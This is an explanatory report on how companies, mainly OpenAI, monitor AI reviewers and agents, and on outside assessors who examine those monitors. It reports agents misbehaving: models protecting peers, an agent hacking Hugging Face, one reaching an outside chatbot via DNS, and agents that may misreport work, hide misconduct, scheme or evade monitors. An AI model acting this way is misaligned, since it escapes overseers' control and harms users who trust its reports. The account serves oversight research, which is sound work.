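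Seeded cases should therefore resemble real traffic in length, spelling mistakes and changes of subject. To check this, the company can ask people or another model to pick the seeded cases out of the queue. If they succeed far more often than chance, the reviewer may be able to do so too. A much higher score on seeded cases than in blind re-review would be another warning sign, if the two sets of cases are about equally difficult.

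### Comparing versions of the reviewer

Before a company replaces an AI reviewer with a new version, it can run both on the same conversations. If they agree on 9,800 out of 10,000, people need to read only the other 200 to find out which users would be treated differently and whether the change is an improvement. This is an efficient way to catch new mistakes, but it misses any error that both versions make.

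Comparing a new version of a reviewing model with the old one works best on recent real conversations, if the company still has the text. On a fixed set of tests, the new version might score higher because it has learned to recognize them. The company also has to keep the old version running, which may be impossible if it rents the model from someone else.

A rented model may also change without notice. Researchers who had published a study of models protecting each other reran their tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and got different results. Researchers who replicated the study suspect that Google had changed something behind the interface, but they couldn't confirm it. They also found that more reasoning made Gemini more protective of its peers and GPT-5.2 less so. A company that changes the amount of reasoning should therefore repeat the comparison, even if the model stays the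 same.

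## OpenAI's agent monitoring and its outside assessors

A reviewer model can look for harmful actions by an AI agent instead of dangerous requests from a user. OpenAI runs such a monitor on agents that customers build with its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reviews both the agent's reasoning and its actions.

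Suppose the insurance company has an agent that removes duplicate claims from a database. The agent decides that all claims closed more than ten years ago are duplicates, and deletes them. The monitor reviews actions after they happen, so it may not flag the deletion until the claims are gone. OpenAI can then stop the agent from doing more, but that doesn't restore the claims.

The monitor is no substitute for misuse review. An agent that faithfully carries out a thief's orders has interpreted its instructions correctly.

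### When OpenAI stops an agent and what the customer learns

OpenAI can stop a conversation only if it recognizes the next request as part of it. It can if the insurer uses OpenAI's Responses API with one of three features that link requests, such as preserving the model's reasoning between them. Without these features, OpenAI still monitors the agent and can send alerts, but doesn't stop it automatically. The monitor doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks apply there. The insurer could therefore lose the automatic stop, or the monitoring itself, because of a choice its programmers made for unrelated reasons.

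When OpenAI blocks a request, the insurer's software usually receives the error code "misalignment_policy_violation". Despite the name, OpenAI warns that a flag only means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. The insurer may have wanted the old claims removed. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so after a false alarm the insurer would probably have to start the job again.

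The insurer can also subscribe to alerts. Each alert provides an identifier that the insurer's software uses to look up the category of concern, the identifiers of the affected request and answer, and whether OpenAI registered a block. A registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The field for the reason can be empty, including for customers with zero data retention, and otherwise contains only a description of the category. The insurer needs its own records to find out what the agent did. OpenAI says the alerts are not a complete audit history. It doesn't specify whether any of its employees read the flagged conversation, and it doesn't describe a way for customers to report that a flag was wrong.

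### Records when the agent is the suspect

A reviewer investigating a user relies mainly on the user's messages, but a reviewer investigating an agent has to compare what it did with what someone asked it to do. The insurer's record would need to include the original request to remove duplicates, the agent's access rights, each delete command and the number of claims it removed. It should also identify the model version, because the same version may be making the same mistake for other customers.

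The agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should distrust everything a potentially hostile agent writes, including its reasoning, and protect the systems that record it as they would any critical security system. An agent that deleted the wrong claims might report that it had removed the duplicates as requested. The insurer should therefore rely on the database's log, kept where the agent can't change it, and send OpenAI's alerts to an inbox the agent can't open. Rein notes that agents are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct and recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

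Flags on agents should also go to different people than flags on users. Telling a suspected user can help a wrongdoer avoid detection, but an agent's user is often the victim and needs to know while they can still restore a backup. If the agent broke into another company's server, that company needs to know as well. OpenAI's instructions for customers don't cover this.

The public also has more reason to hear about a misbehaving model than about a novelist's chat. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary system for investigating and disclosing such behavior in September 2026, along with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. Other customers can use such reports to check their own agents for the same fault.

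### Who reviews alerts inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors its own use of models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The other three are, in order, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

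If each layer can dismiss an alert, some real incidents may never reach a person. The risk is greater because the last three layers probably all use language models, which may make the same mistakes. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits are the better check on shared mistakes if people reread the traffic, because simulated attacks have the same weaknesses as seeded test cases.

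Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. A log with only the time of the flag would make the response look much faster than it was, so the record should also include when a person opened the alert and when the agent stopped.

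*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test in which an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found gaps in the monitoring and ways for agents to avoid it. They examined the system as it stood on July 21, 2026. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported fixing all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated those fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

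The two testers could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report and published a shorter account.

### The four embedded assessments

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four organizations would work inside the company. More of the terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI at length.

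| Assessor | What it assesses | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; in the first stage, selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers use their own platform to analyze models' internal workings | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
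| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not specified in the quoted terms |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, covering released models only |

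None of these assessments covers the review of users' flagged conversations, because OpenAI limited the first phase to models in training and internal use. METR's assessment comes closest in method because it will search real records for failures that the monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run, and it has agreed in principle with OpenAI on another test of the monitors. A search like METR's through dismissed user flags would reveal far more about the novelist's reviewer than any of the four current projects would.

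OpenAI decides what the assessors see, and it can refuse Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of management, but none of these steps involves an arbiter outside OpenAI's structure.

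OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. One person who made such a move is Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo who later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Apollo has also helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It will now assess whether training encourages scheming.

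Financial ties create other conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work, and that description seems fair given the assignment's main audience. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space.

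### Control over publication

OpenAI has given assessors more control over their reports in the past year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) described an arrangement in which assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI approved their publications. One of the contract excerpts OpenAI released made even the agreement's terms confidential. METR (2026) disclosed in its opening note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

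Under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms also rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce and Apollo can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

METR had already made such a statement in August, after two of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the post noted. This is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

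Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board committee will receive the complete report. A serious problem in an unreleased model could therefore stay private in a program that focuses on training and internal use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it would make less sense for a finding that a reviewer model wrongly accuses people, since those people would benefit from learning about it early.

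Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it could also suppress true accounts. Two employees reportedly wanted to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case. If they had told an assessor working under these terms, the assessor would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as a log of the decision, before publishing their account. If OpenAI refused to confirm an account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

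### What an ordinary security audit tests

Many cloud companies reassure business customers with a *SOC 2* report. To produce it, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, meaning its rules and safeguards, against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

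Suppose a chatbot company requires a manager's approval before an employee opens a flagged conversation. An auditor might select 40 cases from the past year in which an employee opened one and check that a manager had approved each beforehand. This is worth doing because it could expose employees who bypass the rule.

But suppose another control requires a reviewer model to process every flag within an hour. A model that dismissed every flag after two seconds would satisfy it. The company could add a control that requires a quarterly accuracy test, and the auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and followed up on the results, but the company would still have chosen the test conversations and the passing score. SOC 2 has an optional category for whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. That category is easier to apply to payroll, where an auditor can recalculate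 the right answer, than to a judgment about whether a user's question about bombs is for a novel.

Testing that judgment would take a blind re-review of real cases, including dismissed ones. The security audit would also help, because an assessor's sample is only as reliable as the log it comes from.

### Assessors who depend on the company's permission

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive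 conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on September 29, argued that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, enough resources and influence on decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot with restricted access. The pilot falls short of Apollo's own standard, though Apollo presents it as a step toward embedded evaluations.

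Unlike the auditors required by the Digital Services Act, OpenAI's assessors work by invitation, so one that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's experience is some evidence against this worry, because OpenAI announced further work with METR in November, a month after METR published its findings about gaps in the monitoring.

Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote to its oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and had weakened work with outside organizations (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three acknowledge that several versions of events are circulating, and their letter gives only one side of the dispute. But if employees believe that helping an assessor could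 get them fired, formal access to them will be much less useful.

Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is probably its best protection under the current terms, because readers can see where OpenAI limited the assessment. The disclosure will cover only records that Transluce knows to request, and OpenAI's employees are the people most likely to mention the others.
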